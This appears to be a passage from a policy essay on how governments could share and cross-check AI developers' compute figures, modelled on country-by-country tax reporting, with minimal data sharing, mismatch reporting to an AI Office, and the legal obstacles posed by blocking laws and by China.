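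Under country-by-country tax reporting, every participating country where a group operates receives the whole report. A compute version should share less. Malaysia needs only the Malaysian row to check its operator's figures, not the rows for the clusters in Canada and Ireland. Canada and the EU could receive the full table because they are responsible for checking the developer's total.

The governments could also exchange only the result of a comparison. Canada would send Malaysia the developer's figure of 6.91 million chip-hours, and Malaysia would reply that its operator's figure differed by more than 10%. Canada would request the full figures only after a mismatch like this, which it would also report to the AI Office. An honest developer's details would stay with its home and host states, but the AI Office would have to trust both states to compare the figures properly.

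Official exchange has one advantage over asking a developer or operator for records directly, because a host state that joined the agreement would remove much of the legal risk that blocking laws create for operators on its territory. China is the hardest case because Beijing would have to approve the exchange.
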